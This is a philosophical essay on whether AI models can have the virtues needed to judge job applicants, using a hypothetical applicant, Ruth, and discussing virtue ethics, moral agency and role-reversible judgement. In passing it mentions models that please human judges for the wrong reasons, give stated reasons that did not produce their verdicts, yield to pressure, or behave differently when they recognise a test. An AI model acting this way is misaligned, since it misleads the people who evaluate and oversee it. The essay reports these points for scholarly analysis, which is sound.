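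What the system learns then depends on who supplied the verdicts. Groff and Symons warn that machine learning pulls a system towards whatever is normal in its training data, which would make it conformist. This is a serious problem in hiring, because the verdicts come from earlier recruiters, who may have rejected every ship's engineer they saw.

### Can a system learn what nobody can write down?

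The second premise is plausible, and its best-known modern defence is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell sees a virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require. He argues that however carefully someone wrote down what a virtuous person knows, applying that code mechanically would look wrong in some cases.

This is a strong objection to older AI systems, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand, but nobody writes the rules for a system that learns from cases. Its designers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs match them. *An alternative account of moral skill* describes human moral skill in similar terms, as trained patterns of activity in the brain, each containing an enormous amount of information about the situation. If that is right, we should expect that wise people can't state their rules, and the same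 inability need not prevent a machine from judging well.

Groff and Symons anticipate systems that learn from cases, and reply that such systems still only generalise from their examples. But their argument depends on two meanings of "code". McDowell claims that no rule stated in terms like "diploma", "gap" and "promise" always gives the right answer. A trained network is consistent with that claim, because its numbers aren't a rule in those terms. Excluding machines would require the premise that no computation could produce wise judgements, and cases about geraniums don't support that premise.

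In making the stronger claim, Groff and Symons openly hold that practical wisdom does not consist of regular sequences at all, and that anyone who believes in such wisdom must accept an Aristotelian metaphysics, in which things act through their powers and laws only describe the results. A reader who thinks that the recruiter is sometimes wise and that his brain follows ordinary physical regularities has no reason to accept the premise.

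A more practical weakness of learning from cases is that exceptions are rare. Aquinas held that experience reduces the endless variety of particular cases to a limited, manageable number that usually occur. A statistical model does roughly the same, and this helps least with cases that hardly ever occur. A model trained on the hospital's own records would have few or no ship's engineers to learn from.

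A general language model is in a better position, since its training text covers ships, boilers and people who give up work to nurse a parent. It can also reason from the purpose of a requirement, as Aristotle asks of an equitable judge. The hospital could test this with invented applications in which the wording and the purpose lead to different decisions. A prudent model would fail the man who worked for one week in March and pass Ruth, whereas one that sticks to the wording would do the reverse. The prudent model would also fail Ruth if she had spent the two years travelling, whereas one that accepts any sympathetic story would still pass her.

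The model may still fail to gain experience from the job itself. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that an agent without persistent memory cannot carry its failures from one episode to the next. If the model wrongly rejects a ship's engineer in March, it will probably do the same in June, unless someone discovers the mistake and retrains the model or adds the case to its instructions. People forget too, but a recruiter embarrassed by such a mistake tends to remember it.

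### The first-person perspective

Davis (2019), a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Wisdom?* without relying on rules. Davis assumes that AI will eventually surpass people on every question of fact, and asks what would be left for human judges to do. Davis proposes that judging cases requires moral judgement, that moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, and that AI cannot have one, but calls this only the beginnings of an argument.

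The second step relies on the difference between making a decision and describing or predicting it. Even from a perfect forecast of what he will do about Ruth, the recruiter could not learn what he ought to do. For the third step, Davis argues that the best scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the self do not fit with how making a decision seems from the inside, and that AI belongs entirely to the world that science describes. But those accounts are about human beings, who have a first-person perspective anyway. The mismatch may therefore show that the science is incomplete, and we can't infer from it which physical systems have such a perspective.

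Even if Davis is right, the argument may not apply to most hiring. Davis accepts that AI could work out intermediate goals once someone gives it ultimate ones. The hospital supplies the ultimate goal, equipment that works when patients need it. Whether experience with boilers serves that goal is largely a question of fact.

But the two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. Davis discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that interpreting a law involves judging both how well a reading fits the existing sources and how justified it is, and warns that these judgements are hard to disentangle. Similarly, deciding what counts as "equivalent" to a diploma may involve a view on how much the hospital should care about giving people a second chance. If it does, a model that settles the meaning for four hundred applicants also settles some of the hospital's ends.

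### The wise-machines programme

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) agree with Groff and Symons that nobody could write down all the rules of wisdom. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that machines will have to learn wisdom in other ways.

Johnson and colleagues say that people need wisdom for problems that analysis can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, for example, or the situation may be far outside anyone's experience. People then fall back on rules of thumb and on stories about what causes what. These often conflict, so people also need to manage their own thinking by looking for missing information, choosing between rules of thumb, and checking for absurd results. Johnson and colleagues call these metacognitive strategies. They give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague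 because he knows the patient's history better than she does. "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both good advice, and she is wise because she knows which to follow in this case.

Groff and Symons think ordinary training could never teach a machine to make this kind of choice, but Johnson and colleagues want to train this ability directly. A developer might first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, for example, and then to act accordingly. The developer could also train the model's answers together with its explanations of how it chose a strategy. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the usual method, which rewards only the output, can produce a model that pleases human judges for the wrong reasons.

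At least one large developer has a similar aim. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting its model Claude to identify the best action in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. That is almost a definition of equity, but stating the aim doesn't show that Anthropic has achieved it.

Wisdom in this sense is narrower than Aristotle's, because it consists of strategies that a swindler could also use. Johnson and colleagues observe that people with wise metacognition tend to be more oriented towards the common good, and suggest that wise machines might be too. This is weak evidence, because those people had upbringings and reputations, which no machine has in the same way. But this narrower wisdom may be enough for an evaluator whose employer has set a decent goal.

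Prudence is difficult to test for, since an evaluator can reach the right verdict on Ruth for a bad reason. Johnson and colleagues propose giving models detailed new dilemmas and scoring the reasoning as well as the answer, as psychologists already do with people. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compares language models with professional judgement in urban planning, which it treats as a form of phronesis. This kind of test is more relevant to hiring than puzzles about promises, because planners, like hiring evaluators, have to apply general policies to particular cases.

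The standard is only as good as the professionals who set it. If the recruiters in Lauren Rivera's study of elite firms had supplied the answers, a model could have scored well by preferring applicants who shared the recruiters' hobbies. Johnson and colleagues think no advance test can replace seeing how a system does in the real world, so they want it introduced slowly.

### Broken legs

A prudent evaluator must also know when to set a rule aside. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally preferred statistical formulas to experts' opinions, described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include broken legs, because they are too rare, but you would be foolish to stick with 90%.

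The difficulty is that many things look like broken legs. Suppose a rule marks 1,000 applicants as suitable or unsuitable and is right about 700 of them. A recruiter overrides it on 100, reversing its verdict each time. Each override loses a correct verdict if the rule was right and gains one if it was wrong:

| Rule right on the 100 overridden cases | Correct verdicts lost | Correct verdicts gained | Total right out of 1,000 |
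|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 660 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 680 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 700 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 740 |

The first row is what we would expect if he chose the 100 cases at random, since the rule is right 70% of the time. The recruiter in the second row has some insight, because he picks cases on which the rule does worse than usual, but he still lowers the total by 20. Discretion helps only if the evaluator can find cases in which the rule is wrong more often than it is right, and an evaluator with only a little insight can't do that.

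Overriding the rule well gets harder as the rule improves. If the rule is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, there are only 100 real exceptions to find, and 100 random overrides would reduce the number of correct decisions to 820.

The totals count all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose all 100 overrides turn a rejection into an interview, and that missing a good applicant is three times as bad as wasting an interview. The recruiter in the second row then rescues 40 good applicants, which is enough to justify 120 wasted interviews, and wastes only 60. With those weights, an interview is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 25% chance of being suitable. So the hospital has good reason to give recruiters more freedom to interview an applicant whom the rule rejects than to reject one whom it accepts, especially as nobody ever sees the mistakes that the second kind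 of override creates.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is a specific fact that anyone can check, the formula left it out, and its relevance is obvious. Ruth's work on the boilers meets these conditions quite well, but "she came across well on the phone" does not. The hospital could require anyone who overrides the rule to write down the fact that justified it, and later compare the results with what the rule would have done. How well real managers do when they overrule a hiring test is an empirical question.

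The same arithmetic applies whether a person or a machine does the overriding. A hospital could let a language model overrule a simple score, and the same test would apply to the model as to the recruiter. If the model found the real exceptions more reliably than he did, anyone claiming that exceptions require a human being would need a reason other than accuracy.

### Losing the practice

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman accept that algorithms may come to hire more fairly than people do, but they worry about how delegation affects the people who used to judge. They follow Aristotle in arguing that we acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly exercising it as a wise person would. For many adults, the main opportunities to practise are ordinary decisions at work, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. If machines take over these decisions, people will get less practice, and their judgement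 may deteriorate in private life as well.

They compare this to the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him 11 months, less than the two-year minimum, and let him out during the day to work. The prosecution appealed, a higher court insisted on the minimum, and Forer imposed it and then resigned. The case illustrates how a job loses its meaning better than it illustrates how people lose a skill, since Forer already had practical wisdom when the rules stopped her from using it.

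One reply is that if the model would judge Ruth better, she can reasonably complain if the hospital uses a recruiter instead for the sake of his moral development. She applied to get a job, not to give him practice. We do let trainee surgeons operate on patients, but under supervision, and because later patients will need surgeons. Eisikovits and Feldman call this kind of objection powerful, but they are not convinced that fairer results are worth the loss, because people also value their own ability to judge. That may show that the recruiter loses something important, but it doesn't explain why Ruth should accept a worse evaluation to prevent it.

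Recruiters may also learn little from screening as it is now done. Repetition produces wisdom only if people do the task well and can find out when they have gone wrong. A recruiter who rejects sixty people in an afternoon, and never hears how any of them would have done, is mostly practising judging people too quickly.

Yang, in *Against Moral Deference* (2026), replies that AI could help people develop practical wisdom, provided that people keep the final authority. Machines would take over tiring lower-order tasks, leaving people more attention for difficult ones, and people could learn from every disagreement with a machine. Yang also argues that advanced systems would still lack the moral perception that responsibility requires. Because people cannot pass responsibility on to these systems, they have a decisive incentive to keep the final authority.

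The point about disagreement is a good one, but the recruiter would have to record his own verdict on Ruth before seeing the model's. If he sees the model's score first, he may simply agree with it, leaving no disagreement to learn from. The claim about incentives is less convincing, because an employer that abdicates has given up the final decision in practice, whether or not it has escaped responsibility. The lower-order tasks may also be where people learn to do the difficult ones. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether wise machines would strengthen or weaken human wisdom.

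The worry is most serious when a model gives the first verdicts and experienced people decide on exceptions, an arrangement that otherwise looks attractive. Those people can recognise an exception because they have read thousands of ordinary applications. If their successors see only the cases the model refers to them, the hospital may eventually have nobody who can tell whether the model is referring the right ones. The hospital could guard against this by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications from start to finish, which would also show how often they and the model disagree.

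## Whether acting virtuously is the same as having virtues

A model might ask Ruth about her two blank years, admit it is unsure about marine certificates, and see why looking after boilers counts as recent work. A defender of the virtue argument can accept all this and still object that the model is only acting as an empathetic, humble and prudent person would. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a virtue is.

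### Two accounts of virtue

Aristotle points out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write, without being a grammarian. He thinks the same is true of just and generous acts. Someone acts from virtue only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does so from a settled character. He must also have the right feelings, so a man who gives to the poor but resents it is not yet generous. If the recruiter phones Ruth only because his manager is watching, he does the right thing without having the virtue.

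On the functional view, a virtue is whatever reliably produces virtuous conduct. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst gives the example of a knife, whose virtue is sharpness because a sharp knife cuts well. The knife needs no motives to have this virtue. Ohlhorst thinks that early chatbots and image generators had the virtues of a knife and not those of a knight, because their skills served narrow purposes and they could not develop those skills on their own.

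Even the functional view requires more than a run of correct verdicts. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose theory Ohlhorst recommends for AI, says that a success shows competence only if the competence explains the success. If the model passes Ruth because it rewards long covering letters, it is right by luck and will eventually misjudge other applicants. So how the evaluator reaches its verdicts matters on both accounts, but they differ on whether it also needs the right motives and feelings.

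### Fairer than people?

Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, argues that AI may come to surpass people in some intellectual virtues. This claim depends on defining virtues by their function. Under that definition, an algorithm can have virtues, and "virtue" is shorthand for behaviour that stably resembles virtuous human action.

One example is intellectual fairness, which stereotypes undermine. Children show racial and sexist biases by the age of three to five, and most studies of training against unconscious bias find no significant effect. Algorithms that stereotype often do so because biased people supplied their training data. Engineers can remove variables, change their weights or resample the data, and fatigue does not make the corrected system revert to its old bias. Van Eyghen expects people to remain better than AI at creativity and intellectual autonomy,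 though the forecast about creativity already looks dated.

This argument is about what algorithms could become. Van Eyghen also cites a study in which commercial face-classification software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Van Eyghen knows of no sound experiment comparing people and algorithms on the same classification task. Correcting a system is also difficult, because software that isn't given an applicant's race can often infer it from an address or a school.

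An Aristotelian could accept the whole case and reply that it shows how software might give fairer results, not that software has the virtue of fairness. Van Eyghen allows for this reply. To take the objection further, the Aristotelian needs a reason to think that the missing motives and feelings matter.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer such a reason in their objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, which is less of a problem for systems that learn from cases. The other would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because the weapon still would not act for the right reasons.

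They describe a racist who enlists in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, and who kills only legitimate targets. Something is wrong with what he does, although a good soldier would have fired the same shots. They also describe a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. An army may be unable to keep out every sociopath, but choosing to deploy large numbers of them would be much worse. Similarly, a hospital will always have some indifferent recruiters, but if it adopts an indifferent model, it chooses to make indifferent evaluation its standard practice.

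The argument depends on the premise that machines cannot have reasons of their own. On one theory, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires an attitude of treating some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues think that a machine can meet neither requirement. They had in mind systems that could not hold a conversation, so the premise was easier to accept in 2015 than it is now.

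The best reply is Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), which argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't require consciousness. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. When a teacher wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, we identify her desire by what it leads her to do. If a state counts as a belief, desire or intention because of its role in producing action, a machine without consciousness could have such states. Semler claims only that such a machine is conceivable, not that anyone has built one.

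A critic could answer that the teacher wants the marker for the sake of something else, and that this chain of desires has to end in something that matters to her. Semler traces it to the teacher's wish to share what she knows, and says that this wish doesn't need a feeling either. The teacher may feel fulfilled when she succeeds, but she doesn't feel fulfilled while she is looking for the marker. This seems right about most desires, but everyone we know to have such desires is also conscious, so it is hard to tell whether the desires could exist without any feeling in the background.

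The soldier examples also fit hiring imperfectly. The racist's hatred insults his victims, whereas the model has no hostile motive. The sociopath is a closer match, but he surely makes us uneasy partly because we wonder what he will do when nobody is watching. Even if the objection is sound, Purves and colleagues present it as a strong reason against using machines for life-and-death decisions, one that could be outweighed if machines made fewer mistakes. The virtue argument works only if the objection rules out machines entirely, and does so for job applications.

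### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines one that gives to charity, keeps promises and apologises. Véliz argues that this zombie would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it.

Véliz's argument depends on consciousness, specifically sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral agent has to respond to moral reasons, and a reason is something that matters to the agent. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave. It must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The values of a machine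 that cannot feel are at most "items on a list" with numbers attached.

A functionalist would say that a being that acts like a moral agent in every respect is one. Véliz gives two answers:

- Algorithms may never manage it, because they follow stand-ins for moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children.
- If we treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that make and use them will escape blame.

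Neither answer affects the case of the behavioural twin. The first doesn't apply because the twin, by stipulation, vaccinates the children and counts the boilers. The second is a good reason to continue to hold companies responsible, but it is about the effects of calling a machine a moral agent, not whether the machine is one. The hospital could use the twin and still accept all the blame.

The remaining claim, that understanding requires feeling, is plausible for pain, since a being that had never felt any would not fully understand why it is bad to stand on someone's foot. But an evaluator doesn't need to have suffered to see that two years of repairing boilers keeps a mechanic's skills current. The claim is more relevant when the hospital considers how a decision would affect the applicant, for example if Ruth asks it to waive a requirement because of hardship.

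A recruiter who tells a language model about the boilers may well change its verdict, so Véliz's claim that you can only programme an algorithm, never persuade it with good reasons, also no longer describes algorithms well. But the recruiter may also change the verdict just by sounding doubtful, so it is more useful to ask how well the model can distinguish a reason from pressure.

### A life in which decisions matter

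Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, relies on a different premise. In one hypothetical case, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another decade in poorer health, and if they don't, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects us to find this shallow. We don't react this way to Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage interest, or to Charles, who lets a garage decide how to fix his car.

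Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, says the difference is that an ethical decision belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sums for him, but if Adam chooses badly, he is the one who will feel remorse. We also listen to moral advice partly because of who gives it, so a sentence that is profound when a wise person says it may be banal on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because they have no life that remorse could ruin or that could give weight to their words.

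This fits Adam much better than it fits the recruiter. Adam's decision is his because the patient is his father. If the recruiter falls ill, a colleague takes over Ruth's application, and nobody thinks something essential has been lost. Organisations create roles like the recruiter's partly so that it won't matter who fills them. Some of the work, such as checking whether a marine certificate covers electrical systems, is much like the garage's. Ruth needs an accurate assessment from the recruiter, not advice on how to live, so his life story adds little.

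Sparrow concludes that the ethics in AI's decisions is always the work of people, and that designers or users are responsible for whatever the machine does. This is a good argument against a hospital that blames its software. But it doesn't stop the hospital from using the software and answering for the results. (Whether someone with nothing at stake is entitled to judge Ruth is a separate objection, which would remain even if machines had every virtue.)

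### A sense of justice without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether an AI system without feelings could meet the conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls set for being a person in matters of political justice. One condition is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand and apply principles of justice and to act from them. (The other is the ability to form and pursue a view of one's own good.)

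Rawls expected nearly every citizen to meet these conditions, so they can't be very demanding. Understanding the principles takes no more than ordinary schooling. The hard condition is acting *from* the principles and not merely in accordance with them. This sounds like Aristotle's distinction and seems to require the right inner state.

According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Rawls wanted this because he was worried about people who keep to fair terms while it suits them and defect as soon as they have the upper hand. Such people are a problem because their compliance is fragile, whatever they feel. Acting from a principle can therefore mean being disposed to follow it across a wide range of circumstances, including when breaking it would be advantageous. A machine could get this disposition from training, written principles or software that blocks forbidden actions. Howells-Whitaker and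 Lazar do not think that current systems have a sense of justice, or that one will appear without deliberate design.

This is the best available account of how a machine could have something like a motive without feelings. Its weakest part is the software that blocks forbidden actions. If a colleague intercepts every unfair letter the recruiter writes, the hospital treats applicants fairly, but the recruiter still has no sense of justice. A disposition seems to belong to an evaluator only if it shapes the judgement itself.

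The argument also relies on Rawls's aim. He wanted an idea of the person that citizens could share whatever they believed about minds, so he left out contested theories. A theory of virtue doesn't have to leave them out, and an Aristotelian can insist that virtue requires feelings. But a hospital is somewhat like Rawls's state, because its applicants also disagree about minds. It may do better to choose an evaluator on grounds that all of them can check.

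### What Ruth loses

Suppose the good recruiter and the twin each consider Ruth. Both phone her, count the boilers, turn her down because she has never scheduled other people's work, and tell her why. It is not obvious what complaint she could have about the twin that she would not have about the recruiter.

She gets the same result and the same hearing. Whether she gets an equally good explanation depends on what we mean by "the same reasons". If the twin rejected her because of her postcode and then made up a respectable reason, its explanation is false. So the reasons it gives must be the ones that produce its verdict. That means, for example, that it would have passed her if she had run a repair schedule on board ship.

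A caring recruiter might also offer her a kind of security, because he would have taken trouble over her even if it were inconvenient. But if the twin matches him in all circumstances, it would have done the same.

Still, nobody wished her well. Suppose she finds this out a year later. If a close friend turned out to have felt nothing for her, she would have lost the friendship. Learning it about the recruiter would be more like learning that a warm letter was a template. She would be disappointed, but it is hard to say she was wronged, because she had no right to his goodwill. She does have a complaint if the hospital told her that a person had read her application, but the hospital could have avoided that by being honest.

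An Aristotelian might reply that the twin may be impossible to build. Perhaps good evaluators are consistent because they care, and nothing that didn't care could match them in every case. The virtues would then be necessary in practice. This is a serious possibility, but on this view the inner life is valuable only as a means to good evaluations.

### Telling a twin from a facsimile

A hospital can never be sure that its model's judgments will always match those of good recruiters, only that they have so far. The model may have worked out what each case called for, or it may have reproduced patterns from text about similar cases. Some researchers call this the facsimile problem. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since people learn from patterns too, but it matters because a model that only reproduces patterns is likely to fail on cases unlike those it has seen.

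Ordinary testing doesn't reveal much about such cases. Suppose one application in a hundred is as unusual as Ruth's. A test on 500 old applications would include about five of them, and a model that got all five wrong could still agree with the good recruiter 99% of the time. Getting all five right would be only weak evidence that the model handles unusual cases well, because a model that fails on 45% of them has about a 5% chance of doing so. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the hospital would need to test the model on about 300 unusual cases without a mistake. Finding that many would take about 30,000 applications, so the hospital would have to invent most of them.

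The model's stated reasons are also limited evidence, since they may not be what produced the verdict. However, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work suggesting that researchers can sometimes tell whether those reasons did by examining the model's internal activity. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for our tendency to see a mind behind fluent language, much as we see faces in clouds. They say this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, but not that it is always wrong.

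Models can also give different moral answers when the same facts are described differently. A model might defend Ruth's case when the prompt describes her as a carer returning to work and reject it when the prompt describes an unexplained absence. People do this too, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that leading models are more consistent across such changes than the typical person. But they cite a study in which models' moral reasoning matched or beat people's when the morally relevant features of a case were clear, and fell short when they were unclear, as they are in Ruth's application.

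Some changes in the prompt should change the verdict. If the hospital adds that it will train the new planner in scheduling, a good evaluator would reconsider Ruth. The hospital can test whether the model responds to relevant changes like this one and ignores irrelevant details, although a capable model may recognize the test and behave differently.

Prompts also make it hard to say what has the firm character that Aristotle requires. The same trained model may serve a lenient employer and a harsh one, and either can quickly rewrite its instructions. A good recruiter follows a reasonable policy but objects to a cruel one, and a model would need to do the same before we could call its fairness settled. In practice, the hospital should test the model together with its instructions and the surrounding software, and repeat the tests when any of these changes.

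Kant thought that people could not be certain even of their own motives, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that we cannot fairly ask machines for a proof that we can't supply ourselves. Sparrow replies that we normally see what people feel in their faces and behaviour without inferring it, whereas a machine's output always leaves room for doubt. Both points have some force. We regularly misread colleagues, but we have long experience of how people go wrong, such as by favouring friends or getting tired. We have much less experience of how models fail, which is a reason to test them more heavily but not to conclude that they lack virtue.

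### Virtues on loan from the makers

A middle view is that a machine has no virtues of its own but carries those of its makers. Xu develops this view in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* from Aquinas, for whom a virtue is a lasting quality of the soul that ultimately directs a person towards God. Software cannot have such a quality, but its designers can build their own good purposes into it, giving it what Xu calls "delegated virtues". *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar idea, "virtue-by-proxy", in which virtuous programmers train a system to imitate behaviour such as humility.

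If the virtues belong to the makers, it is unclear who evaluates Ruth. Xu distinguishes trusting someone who shares our values from giving instructions detailed enough to cover every situation, and puts AI in the second category. If the instructions were that complete, whoever wrote them would be the evaluator. The software would only carry out their judgement, so the hospital would not have delegated evaluative authority to a machine.

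But real instructions are never that complete, and none of the makers considered a case like Ruth's. If the model decides what "or equivalent" covers, it can draw only on the general good character its developer tried to give it, which is more like an upbringing than a set of instructions. When a woman interviews job applicants, we don't say her parents are evaluating them, however well they raised her. So we still have to ask whether the model itself has what a good evaluator needs, which is the question the middle view was meant to avoid.

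Xu accepts delegated virtues only if people remain the ones who make moral decisions. That would allow the model to advise the recruiter but not to reject Ruth. A hospital that wanted to go further could review how the model interprets "or equivalent" in a few dozen difficult cases, correct it where necessary, and adopt the result as its own policy. The hospital would then be the evaluator in cases of that kind. In a case that nobody had foreseen or reviewed, it would have to answer to Ruth for a judgement that no person had made.

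## Whether a judge must be open to the same judgement

If a recruiter who lied on his own CV accuses an applicant of lying on hers, he may be right, but she can still ask who he is to accuse her. He lacks standing, the position that entitles someone to judge another person, whether or not the judgement is correct. Perhaps the behavioural twin lacks standing too, because it has never applied for a job and will never be turned down for one. This objection would remain even if machines judged perfectly and had every virtue.

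### Role-reversibility

The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement without relying on its accuracy. People often defend it by pointing out that humans catch errors that machines miss, but the two professors expect this defence to wear thin as machines improve. Their own defence starts from democratic equality, and runs roughly as follows:

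1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so public power must be a way for them to rule themselves.
2. An official's decision about a citizen counts as self-rule only if it applies a constraint that the community has placed on all its members, including the official.
3. The official must therefore be open to the same kind of decision. There must be a meaningful sense in which the two could have swapped roles.
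4. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
5. So a machine's verdict on a citizen is not self-rule, even if it is correct.

They call the condition in the third step role-reversibility. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, quote the passage that explains its purpose. A decision-maker should be able to say that the decision reflects a limit we have all imposed on ourselves, and that "it just so happens that another person, rather than I, must answer to it".

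The criminal jury is the model for judges who are open to the same judgement. Jurors are ordinary citizens who decide a case and then go back to living under the same laws. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this openness to the same judgement explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim it is why juries came about. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

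This argument does not depend on the virtues. It would rule out a wise and kind king who was above the law, but allow a juror with no empathy. Someone could therefore reject premise 1 of the virtue argument and still conclude that machines must not judge people, at least in court.

### Judges who will never be in the dock

Human judges don't often swap places with defendants either. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges and administrators often hold their posts for long periods and decide about people much less fortunate than themselves. A youth court judge is too old to appear there as a defendant, and a well-paid judge is very unlikely to be charged with benefit fraud. The Nation (2026) complains that predominantly white juries judge Black Americans under laws that white people wrote. If role-reversibility requires people to actually change places, a lot of human justice doesn't meet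 that requirement.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that it is not enough that a judge and the person judged could have changed places. They imagine a society that picks a few children at random and makes them rulers for life. Anyone could have been a ruler, but nobody would call the rulers' decisions democratic.

They suggest that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might reply that role-reversibility comes in degrees. A jury would have a lot of it, a career judge less, and a machine none. That seems reasonable, but it makes the condition harder to use as an absolute bar on machine judges. A country with career judges has already given up some role-reversibility in return for expertise, and it could consider giving up more in return for accuracy.

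Equality may even count in favour of machines. Sparks and Jayaram draw on a republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that you are unfree if you depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person is kind. A police officer who decides whether you look suspicious enough to search has this power over you. An automated system has no will, so nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood. But Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, said in its review of the 2019 article that it was no surprise that authoritarian legal systems are among the most supportive of automated judgement, since they place authorities above the citizens they judge. The two views are compatible, because the people who control a machine may be superior to those it judges even though the machine is not.

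Sparks and Jayaram still think something is missing when a machine passes sentence, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They suggest that the person judged should be able to judge the judge in return, by blaming or resenting him, and that he should be vulnerable to this. We can criticise an automated system, but resenting it makes little sense. We could blame its designer, who may say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, and remark that "Society, after all, isn't like a marriage". It probably matters less in hiring than in court. Ruth's rejection is likely to come from an unsigned email even if a person wrote it, so if she is angry, she will be angry with the hospital.

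### Reaching the same ends by other means

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. A democracy may need it while humans do the judging, because with human judges the ideal and the ends are linked. With AI judges they might not be, and then we should ask whether the ends can be achieved another way.

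One such end is restraint, because officials who may face their own decisions have a reason not to make them too harsh. For this, it seems to be enough that the people who make the rules are subject to them, even if the enforcer is not. A speed camera can't be fined for speeding, but it photographs the cars of the people who set the speed limit. It may serve this end better than a traffic officer, who might let a colleague off.

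The idea that a verdict should be the community's own is harder to replace. Suppose a forecaster could predict every election perfectly, and the government stopped holding elections and installed the predicted winners. The same people would be in power, but citizens would have lost their part in choosing them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that a trial resembles an election in this respect. One could answer that a court applies laws citizens have already made, so they governed themselves when they made those laws. This answer works well when the law settles the case, but less well when a judge must choose a sentence between probation and ten years in prison.

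Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues against AI judges on other grounds. It holds that a valid judicial decision must rest on a proper rationale, whereas an AI system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would do so from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. That may be a good objection to some systems, but it concerns how a machine reaches its verdict, not whether the machine is entitled to give one. It also doesn't apply to the behavioural twin, because we stipulated that the reasons the twin gives are the ones that produce its verdicts.

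### Mercy

Mercy, unlike equity, means treating someone less harshly than they deserve. The hospital is being equitable if it counts Ruth's boilers as recent work, because she meets the purpose of the requirement, but merciful if it waives the requirement because she has had a hard two years.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add mercy to their earlier argument. They claim that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". The first claim is plausible, since a judge who could have been the defendant may be readier to show mercy.

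The claim that a machine cannot show mercy needs more support. One could argue that nobody has a right to mercy, so no rule can grant it. If a program spared everyone who met certain conditions, anyone who met them could demand to be spared, and the court would owe them leniency. But this shows only that mercy can't take the form of a published rule, and a system that learns from cases need not have such a rule. The argument that machines cannot have practical wisdom has the same problem.

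Another argument is that a machine can't show mercy, because mercy means giving up a claim of one's own, as when a lender forgives a debt, and nobody owes a machine anything. But defendants don't owe their punishment to the judge either. A merciful judge gives up part of the state's claim on its behalf, and it isn't obvious why a state could not authorise a machine to do the same.

Brennan-Marquez may since have adopted a more cautious position. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of his February lecture, describes mercy as undeserved and as something legal rules cannot fully explain. It concludes that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, which is much easier to defend than a claim of impossibility.

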